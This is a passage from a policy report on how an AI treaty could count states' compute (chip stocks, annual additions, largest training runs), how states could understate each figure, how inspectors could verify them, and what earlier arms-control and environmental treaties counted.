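The stock of installed chips may also become a better guide to frontier development. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold in late 2026, so at least Anthropic seems to be growing that fast. If the two companies keep taking a larger share, a smaller share of chips will be used for work unrelated to frontier models. That would improve the measure for the United States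 but not for a country without such a developer.

### Additions as an early warning

Annual additions show a change in a state's plans before the stock does, because the stock also includes chips from earlier years. They can also give advance warning of a large run, because the chips have to be installed and then used for several months of training. That warning time is getting shorter. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, but by late 2025 it took only weeks. With a three-month training run, the time between delivery and a finished model would fall from about six months to about four.

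A yearly count of new chips could easily arrive too late. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026. By the formula above, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight days. To provide early warning, a treaty would need to require quarterly reports, or reports of each large order. Orders also give more notice than deliveries. In 2026, for example, OpenAI expected to have more than 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

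The warning should also depend on what the new chips would let a state do. A state that went from 50,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 would have cut the time it needed to repeat Grok 4's training run from 11 months to 67 days. Its 200,000 new chips would have been only 1.5% of the world's additions that year. The United States added almost 50 times as many, but it already had enough chips to repeat the run. If the treaty based its duties on shares of additions, it would place few duties on the state whose capabilities had changed most.

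Annual additions have a serious flaw as a measure of risk, because a state with a large stock of chips can stop buying and appear to contribute no risk. If a state with a million H100-equivalents buys no more and retires a fifth of what remains each year, its gross additions are zero from the first year. After three years it still has 512,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 33 days.

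A state that stopped buying chips would fall behind others that kept buying, so it would be less likely to develop new dangerous abilities first. But it could still become more dangerous than it was. If training methods improved at the rate Chan and colleagues cite and the state could use them, the 800,000 H100-equivalents it had left after one year could match what 5 million could have done when it stopped buying.

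## How a state could lower each figure without lowering the risk

A state that stops buying chips can truthfully report no annual additions. Most other ways of lowering a figure without lowering the risk also stay within the rules or exploit a loose definition, while a few require a false declaration. Inspectors can catch false declarations, but only better rules can prevent the methods that the current rules allow.

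### Lowering the largest run

Suppose a treaty places heavier duties on states with runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶. The developer could report the work as four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵, each after the first starting from the previous run's final parameters. If the treaty treats these as separate runs, the state stays below the threshold, even though the model is about as capable as one trained in a single run. A rule that adds up all the training behind the final parameters would prevent this. The developer could also train four separate models and combine them, but the result would probably be less capable.

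A developer loses little or no capability by moving work into stages that the rule doesn't count. Under a rule that counts only pre-training, a developer could do less pre-training and more reinforcement learning. The EU's guidelines count both, but they exempt the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A developer could therefore use a lot of compute to generate a dataset, publish it and leave that compute out of the total. Rivals could use the data too, but publishing it wouldn't make the developer's own model less capable.

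Stopping a training run just under a threshold produces a less capable model, but better software can soon make up the difference. At the rate of software improvement that Chan and colleagues cite, this would take about three weeks for a run cut from 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to just under 10²⁶, and about seven months for one cut from 3 × 10²⁶. Inspectors might notice that many runs ended just below the threshold, but stopping there wouldn't break any rule. Duties that rose smoothly with compute would remove the incentive to stop there, though every small dispute about what to count would then affect a state's duties.

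If the treaty assigns runs by location, a state can lower its largest-run figure by training abroad, without losing any capability. Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 to build AI models in data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Assigning runs to the developer's state would deal with this case.

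A state could lower its figure for the largest training run if its companies used a model that a foreign developer trained instead of training their own. Open-weight models lag the frontier by only a few months, so the state could report no training and still run huge numbers of copies of a nearly current model. Some of the risk would fall, because the state would no longer be developing new dangerous abilities first. But the dangers that grow with the number of copies would remain.

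| Way to lower the figure | Cost in capability | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Report one model's training as several runs | Almost none | Add up all training behind the final parameters |
| Train separate models and combine them | Some | The same |
| Move work into uncounted stages | Little or none | Count every stage, which is hard for synthetic data |
| Stop just under a threshold | Weeks to months of progress | Make duties rise smoothly |
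| Train in another state | None | Assign runs by developer |
| Use a foreign developer's model | A few months' lag | None, but a chip count covers the copies |

### Lowering the installed stock

Renting chips abroad lowers a state's figure for installed chips if the treaty counts them by location. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly one million H100-equivalents abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty in that estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Counting by owner leaves a similar gap, since most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

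ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader replied that Chinese limits on exporting user data were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems right that the delay matters less, since distance from China doesn't affect a run that stays inside one foreign data centre. If so, a state that rents abroad loses little capability, although the host or the supplier's government can cut off access.

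A state could also declare chips retired but keep using them. The effect depends on the age of its stock. If its stock grows 3.3-fold a year, writing off every chip more than two years old lowers the reported figure by only about 9%. If it buys the same number of chips every year and they last five years, writing them off after three lowers the reported figure by 40%. The simplest safeguard is to keep counting a chip until an inspector has seen it destroyed or another state has added it to its own register.

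### Chips designed to fit a legal definition

Nvidia's chips for China show how designers respond to a regulatory definition. The American rule of October 2022 restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 legally by slowing their links. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year, according to ChinaTalk.

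Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimate that the slower links reduced performance by only 10% to 30%. DeepSeek developed both V3 and R1 on H800s. A treaty that used the 2022 definition to decide which chips to count would have left out 71% of the compute that China had bought from Nvidia by the end of 2023.

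The October 2023 rule was much stricter about computing speed, so complying with it meant a larger loss of speed. By mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell to China. But according to ChinaTalk, the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the new rule, is arguably better than the H100 at running models. A treaty that counted only chips above the 2023 limits would have missed all of China's H20s, which made up about a fifth of China's counted stock at the end of 2025 and an even larger share of its capacity for running models.

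Nvidia was trying to keep a market, but a treaty would give states a similar incentive, because a state could lower its figure by encouraging its own chip makers to build just below the limit. Weighting every chip by its speed and memory, with no cut-off, would remove that incentive. In practice, though, the treaty would need some minimum, or inspectors would have to count gaming computers. Even that minimum would be contentious, because the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as AI chips, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

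### Lowering annual additions

Annual additions depend on delivery dates, which a buyer can easily change. Suppose a treaty starts counting in 2028, and a state planned to buy 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 500,000 in 2028. If it moves 400,000 of the 2028 purchases to 2027, its 2028 figure falls by 80%. It ends 2028 with the same stock as planned and has more chips than planned until then. If duties instead depend on growth since 2027, the state appears to have cut its annual purchases from 700,000 to 100,000. The only real drawbacks are that the state pays earlier and misses any better chips that come out in 2028.

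Buyers may have done this in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that chip shipments to Malaysia rose 366% before the AI Diffusion Rule, which set national quotas, was due to take effect that May. Fear of new tariffs may explain some of the increase. Shipments of computers from Taiwan to Malaysia had also jumped in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its controls on China.

Delaying deliveries has a smaller effect. If a state's additions grow 2.7-fold a year, as the world's did in 2025, December accounts for about 13% of the year's total. Moving those deliveries to January lowers the year's figure by 13%. If the state does this every year, the reduction is only about 8%, because each year's figure also includes the deliveries held over from the previous December. Counting additions over any twelve months, instead of calendar years, would remove most of the gain from either trick,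 except around the date when counting starts.

A state can also have a company in another state buy the chips. Grunewald and Fist report that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. They think neighbouring countries were unlikely to need that many chips, since Southeast Asia had only 300 new AI companies between 2013 and 2024, fewer than Germany. This is suggestive but weak evidence about how many chips went to China, because the invoice address may not be where the chips go, and American cloud companies also build data centres in the region.

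### How many chips went uncounted in China

Chips smuggled into China are the best measured case of hidden stock, and the usual estimates of China's stock leave them out. Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method starts from chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and news investigations, covering about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that compute:

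- American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half did.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

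Epoch AI then adjusted for false reports and undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about 80% of the reporting was accurate and that journalists and investigators had discovered about a quarter of all diversion. This produced a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second assumption affects the result far more, and there is little evidence for it. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its report gives the upper end of the range for this rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

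The other method estimates sales inside China, where reselling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, both of which are very uncertain. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips per year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through sellers whom reporters could find. This gave a median estimate of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

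The final estimate averages random draws from the two results, with more weight on the diversion cases. Averaging draws narrows the range, which is reasonable only if the two methods' errors are largely independent. But the methods share some cases and probably count some of the same chips, so the range should be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates are lower:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
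|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The number of chips and their type contribute about equally to the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's median implies 23% more chips than ChinaTalk's but 47% more compute, because Epoch AI also assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the faster Blackwell generation. The broad agreement between the three estimates is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its sales method from the same pair.

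New evidence can also change these estimates a lot. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was eleven times as high. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

Trade records provide a partly independent check on Epoch AI's estimate. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. That would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, or about 130,000 at $25,000 per H100. The mismatch could account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of the mismatch may have an innocent explanation, because an importer may record where a server was made while the exporter records where it went next.

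The mismatch is visible only because China recorded the imports. American law banned the sales, but China had no reason to leave them out of its records. It would have a reason under a treaty that gave it heavier obligations for having more chips. Comparing trade records works only if at least one of the two states keeps honest records.

Records of individual shipments show much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, together worth $13.4 million. That is less than half a percent of the mismatch between Malaysia and China. The shipment that Malaysian customs stopped in October 2026 was worth almost as much as those 50 combined (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

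Epoch AI's median estimate implies that the usual count missed about 36% of the chips inside China at the end of 2025, with a range of 20% to 58%. A count under a treaty with good access might miss fewer, because these estimates come from journalists, researchers and a small enforcement agency. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024 and one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. But a government might hide chips more easily than the smugglers did, because they were private businesses and it would control its own customs service.

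### What inspectors could check now

Chipmakers' records are the most useful. Nearly all advanced chips pass through a few factories, so inspectors there could record each chip and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to be enough to control new chips, because secret factories can't yet produce frontier AI chips. They assume that governments cooperate, and they do not analyse legal or commercial obstacles.

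Factory inspections matter most for states that make their own chips. Imports leave a record in another country, but a state could understate its own factories' output. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output already range from under 160,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors can't use production records to locate chips that companies sold before the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten note that public information links 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner. They think researchers could trace much of the rest with more work, but around a million would remain unaccounted for. States would have to declare their existing chips, and inspectors would have to compare these declarations with sales records.

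Inspectors can then visit the declared sites and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) emphasises that this needs no new technology. In the Megaspeed case, someone discovered that 50,000 chips were missing by comparing imports with what was on site. But a single visit isn't enough. Nvidia inspected one order of 2,400 H100s in Malaysia because of its size, and the chips still went to China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds cameras that stay in place between visits.

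Satellite images and power use can help find large undeclared sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one study, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but they acknowledge that this limit rests on a single study. They can't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

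Power use alone is weak evidence that a site houses many AI chips. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and many smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too.

Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. One such cluster is 0.5% of a stock of a million chips, so missing it hardly affects the count. It could nonetheless complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 67 days at 35% utilisation. Twenty such clusters would match the cluster in the Arden example if developers could link them efficiently. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

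Whistleblowers and interviews could help check all three figures. Large projects employ many people, and a technician may know about a hidden cluster or an unreported training run that satellites can't detect.

### Checks that still need development

Inspectors today could read a developer's records of its training runs and interview its staff, but they would have little way to prove that the records were complete. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious work.

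To show that the chips had too little time left for an undeclared run, a data centre's operator logs all their jobs, and inspectors confirm a sample of the entries. This gets harder as a state's stock of chips grows. Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, which is 2.8% of a year's capacity in a state with a million H100-equivalents. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the logs would have to account for more than 97% of all chip time in that state, and 99.8% in a state with 14 million H100-equivalents.

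Inspectors could check an entry by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. Developers won't hand over their models and data for this, so the states would first need a data centre that they all trusted to keep secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records everything entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors can tell later whether the operator gave them the real data. The design doesn't cover the rerunning or the search for secret communication devices that would bypass the recorder.

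Another approach is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip that issues receipts for the chip's work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that one part of the software alone, which would translate a chip's programs into a form inspectors can check, would take about four person-years.

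However, trusted hardware wouldn't settle what counts as part of a run. One open problem listed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is how to detect compute that enters a run through its supposed training data. An inspector could know exactly how many operations a run took but not how much compute went into making its dataset.

Chips could also report their own location, for example by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Grunewald and Fist want Nvidia to add this feature through software. It could help against smugglers, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) doubts that current chips are secure enough to resist tampering by a state. Harack and colleagues expect new security features inside chips to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the stock. They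 think separate devices attached to the network might take only months to build and deploy, but say much about the cost and difficulty is unknown.

### How much a state could hide, and for how long

| | How much a state could hide | Cost to the state | When others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | A whole run, or most of its size through loose counting rules | Little or no capability | When the model appears, or never |
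| Installed stock | 20% to 58% of the total, judging by China | A higher price and poor technical support | After one to three years |
| Annual additions, by timing | Most of one year's figure | Earlier payment or a short delay | At the next count of the stock |
| Annual additions, by undeclared purchases | About 44%, judging by China in 2025 | The same as for the stock | After one to three years |

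The largest training run is the easiest figure to understate because it uses little of a large state's capacity, and because a developer can lower it just by organising the work differently. Even a state that reported honestly would have trouble proving that it had.

Hiding chips is more expensive. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, although Grunewald and Fist found that they weren't much more expensive than legal ones in 2024. Smuggled chips may also be harder to use well, because Nvidia won't service large clusters of them. The intermediary state can lose financing too. After the smuggling investigations, banks halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

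Discovery of hidden chips has been slow. Megaspeed began importing chips in 2023, and Malaysia was investigating in November 2026 whether the company's Malaysian subsidiary had sent hardware abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The trade mismatch for 2024 and 2025 became public in September 2026. If engineers could link a hidden stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents into one cluster, it could supply in about 16 days as many H100-hours as Grok 4's training took. Inspectors who took even a year to find the stock would be too late to prevent such a run, though they could still correct the state's figure and its duties for later years.

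## What earlier treaties and AI treaty proposals count

Negotiators of arms-control and environmental treaties have often had to choose whether to limit the largest unit, the total stock or the yearly flow. States then tended to put their effort into whatever the treaty did not limit. Some AI treaty proposals draw on this history. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It cites naval, missile and nuclear-test treaties as precedents, but warns that a precedent proves only that states can agree to a limit, and that the limit may still fail.

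### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships in all three ways. It capped each navy's total tonnage, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, banned new ones for ten years. It also listed by name dozens of ships that the powers had to scrap.

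For cruisers, the smaller ships that guarded trade routes, the negotiators could agree only to limit the size of each ship. They set the limit at 10,000 tons, with guns of up to 8 inches, partly because Britain wanted to keep its newest cruisers, which were just under that. Most wartime cruisers had been about half that size. All five navies soon started building cruisers at or near 10,000 tons, and some secretly exceeded the limit.

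In 1927 Britain and the United States tried to agree on a total for cruisers and failed. Britain said it needed about 70, many of them small, to protect the sea routes of its empire. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted a smaller number of large, long-range ships. They agreed on totals in 1930, with separate limits for cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan then built four cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and refitted them with 8-inch guns after the treaties had lapsed.

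Japan's naval staff wanted 70% of the American tonnage in the 1922 naval treaty and got 60%. Supporters in Tokyo argued that Japan would do even worse in an open race against the much richer United States. Opponents saw the ratio as a permanent mark of inferiority, and they eventually won. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. An AI treaty that fixed China's share of the world's chips would probably meet the same objection.

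The parallel with chips is weaker in other ways. A battleship lasted 20 years or more and was useful only for war, while a chip lasts three to six years and might be used entirely for commercial work. A developer can also link several small clusters for one large training run, whereas a navy couldn't join four cruisers to make a battleship. A limit on the size of a single cluster would therefore be easier to get around than a limit on the size of a ship.

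### Missiles and test explosions

SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but the photographs couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. The agreement didn't limit warheads.

Between 1970 and 1975 the United States put missiles with three warheads each into 550 of its 1,054 silos. That raised the number of warheads in the silos from 1,054 to 2,154 without adding a launcher. The United States also fitted 31 submarines with 496 missiles that carried about ten warheads each, and the Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten. SALT I left both sides free to continue, though it didn't cause the increase, since the American programme began before the agreement.

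Senator Henry Jackson, the agreement's best-known American critic, objected that it allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States only 1,054. The Nixon administration replied that the United States was ahead in warheads and bombers. Both were right because they used different measures. START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads directly, to 6,000 on each side, but it counted a bomber without cruise missiles as one warhead however many bombs it could carry.

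A treaty that counted AI chips would repeat the mistake of SALT I, because states could replace old chips with faster ones. Counting in H100-equivalents fixes most of this problem, but it can't account for better software, which lets a state do more with the same chips and which no inspector can see from outside. The comparison with missiles also fails because chips have many uses and can be rented out, so a cluster's user can change overnight.

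The closest precedent for a limit on training runs is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The MIRI draft cites it as a cap that hindered the development of larger warheads. The treaty did not limit the number of smaller tests, and both countries kept testing for years. They also argued about whether particular tests had exceeded the limit, because outside estimates based on seismic waves could be wrong by a factor of about two, according to official American estimates. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure yields. Outside estimates of training compute are usually less accurate than those seismic estimates were.

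### Old stocks or new production

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, which would not limit existing stocks. Two years later the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for such talks, agreed to negotiate, but only by leaving open whether the treaty might also cover stocks. The talks have hardly begun because the Conference decides by consensus. Other disputes delayed them at first, and Pakistan has blocked them since 2009.

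Pakistan argues that India has more fissile material, so a ban on new production would make India's lead permanent. India and the older nuclear powers prefer a ban that covers only future production, which would restrict the older powers very little. The United States, for example, stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988 because it already had plenty.

China could make Pakistan's argument against a ban on new AI chips, since by the counts above the United States had about 12 times China's stock at the end of 2025. But a ban would preserve that advantage only for about as long as one generation of chips lasts, whereas weapons plutonium takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. If nobody bought a chip after 2025 and every chip lasted exactly five years, the American lead would grow to 16 to one by the end of 2029, because a larger share of the American chips were new. By the end of 2030,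 neither country would have any chips left.

The MIRI draft covers both existing and new chips. It argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new production soon far exceeds the existing stock. A million hidden H100-equivalents would fall from 5% of the world stock to less than 2% if that stock grew from 20 million to 60 million, but they could still repeat Grok 4's training run in about 17 days.

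### The ozone formula

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the yearly flow of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It defines a country's use as:

*consumption = production + imports − exports*

This is the same as the formula for gross chip additions. The Protocol also weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, much as counting in H100-equivalents weights each chip by its speed.

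The formula settled a dispute between exporters and importers. The European Community, whose companies exported much of their output, wanted to limit production, which would have been simple to check because few companies made CFCs. The United States and others objected that under a production cap, European companies could supply customers at home first and leave importing countries with most of the cuts. The final text limits both production and consumption. A treaty that capped only chip production would raise the same problem, since the few companies that design and make AI chips would decide which countries went without chips.

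Two other rules in the Protocol seem worth copying. Since 1993, countries have been barred from subtracting exports to non-members, so a country can't lower its figure by sending chemicals outside the treaty. The Protocol also set lighter duties for countries that contributed less to the problem. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year got ten more years to make their cuts, and a fund later helped them with the cost.

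A per-person rule would be a bad fit for AI, however, though it may be a fair way to share economic burdens. A million chips can train the same dangerous model in a country of ten million people as in one of a billion. Yet in 2025 the United States added about 29 H100-equivalents per thousand people and China about 0.4, so a per-person rule would treat China as a very minor contributor.

The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all production of CFCs for the uses it controlled. It was less effective against the CFCs already in refrigerators and insulating foam, which went on leaking for decades. A similar gap would matter more for chips, because existing chips can be switched to a more dangerous use at any time. Exemptions would also be riskier for this reason. The Protocol's members could exempt CFCs for asthma inhalers without much worry, but a chip exempted for recommending films could be used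 to train a model a month later.

Ozone negotiators could also compare countries' reports with measurements of the air. An AI treaty would lack this check because chips leave no comparable trace in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

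### Brazil's historical measure

In 1997, during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, Brazil proposed dividing emission cuts among the developed countries according to how much each had contributed to global warming. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so countries that industrialised early, such as Britain, would have had to make larger cuts than their emissions at the time implied.

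The choice between historical and current emissions made an even bigger difference to developing countries. Brazil projected that developing countries' yearly emissions would match those of developed countries around 2037, but that their contribution to warming would not catch up until the middle of the 22nd century. Developed countries had an obvious interest in counting current emissions, and they could also argue that for most of the time they had been emitting, nobody had known it was harmful. Historical emissions were also hard to measure, especially those from deforestation.

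The Kyoto Protocol instead set percentage cuts from a base year, 1990 for most countries, and governments bargained over each country's percentage. They referred Brazil's method for scientific study. Researchers could calculate historical contributions, but the results depended on choices such as the starting date and which gases to include.

For AI, a historical measure would currently give nearly the same results as a present-day one. Most of the AI chips ever bought are recent, so a state's historical purchases are close to its current stock. If a state's training compute grows fivefold a year, the latest year accounts for 80% of all the compute it has ever used for training. History would matter more if growth slowed. Even then, a chip that has stopped working adds nothing to future danger, unlike carbon dioxide from a power station that closed long ago. Finished models and training methods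 last much longer, so a historical measure for AI would have to track those.

### What AI treaty proposals count

Most proposals for AI treaties limit the size of a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the thresholds in several of these proposals, including those by the researchers Tolga Bilge and Robert Trager and the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds the MIRI draft and the time 100,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold at 35% utilisation.

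| Threshold (FLOP) | Proposal | What applies above it | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Safety regulation | 29 seconds |
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Approval by American and Chinese inspectors | 5 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 48 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | Regulation | 8 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti and Wasil, MIRI draft | Ban | 8 hours |
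| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | Regulation | 3 days |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge | Ban | 8 days |

These thresholds are lower than most in domestic laws, and so low that a state with one large cluster could break a ban overnight.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global compute cap in 2023. They chose training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, called it imperfect, and wanted members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Members would also report the size and location of their own large clusters. The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now train mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading would leave out most of the computation in a modern training run.

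Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would require audits of training runs above a compute threshold, rather than ban them outright. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommended for domestic law, and it relies less than a ban would on compute being an accurate measure of danger.

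The MIRI draft measures both training runs and chips. It bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. It counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, which avoids the problem in Miotti and Wasil's definition. MIRI's researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but they say nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

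States would also have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, move it to a monitored site and update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable.

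Better training methods would quickly weaken this limit. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, or after a year and a half at the faster rate that Chan and colleagues cite. Inspectors can't watch every computer that powerful, so the draft also bans research into better general training methods. This ban is much more intrusive than anything in the naval or missile treaties, but a compute limit can do little without it.

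The draft gives annual additions a smaller role. It would let the United States and China, the first members of its executive council, cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. The cap would allow for replacements and modest growth, but stop states from building up enough chips to leave the treaty and quickly train a dangerous model. The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because a chip lasts a few years and a factory can keep making new ones for many more. Building such factories would not raise a state's score on any of the three measures until the factories produced chips.

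*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes production caps. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster as examples of the figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster of that speed has about 100,000 H100s and could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three days, so limiting clusters to that size would do almost nothing to enforce the limit on runs.

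Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026. Seven included a register of chip locations, six tracked chip production and only two capped it. Most of the proposals thus count chips to help enforce limits on their use. Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the MIRI draft also set the same training limits for every member, so they are poor precedents for a treaty that gives heavier duties to states with more chips or larger training runs.

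### Proposals from 2026

The 2026 papers mostly develop these ideas further. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on an earlier MIRI proposal. It would limit training runs, monitor data centres and closely track new chips. People could keep using existing models, on the grounds that these aren't catastrophically dangerous. If a model that dangerous already existed, states would also have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it. Installed chips would then matter for the models they could run as well as those they could train. The best models of 2026 did well enough in hacking tests that it isn't clear how long the exemption for existing models would remain safe.

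Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a limit on training compute should end. Finke examined earlier treaties, including the Washington treaty, START and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit in steps.

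Members could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty buys enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Even if a treaty limited only training runs, its members would therefore have to watch how quickly outsiders add chips.

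None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and notes that they depend on monitoring technology that isn't ready.

### The American quotas of 2025

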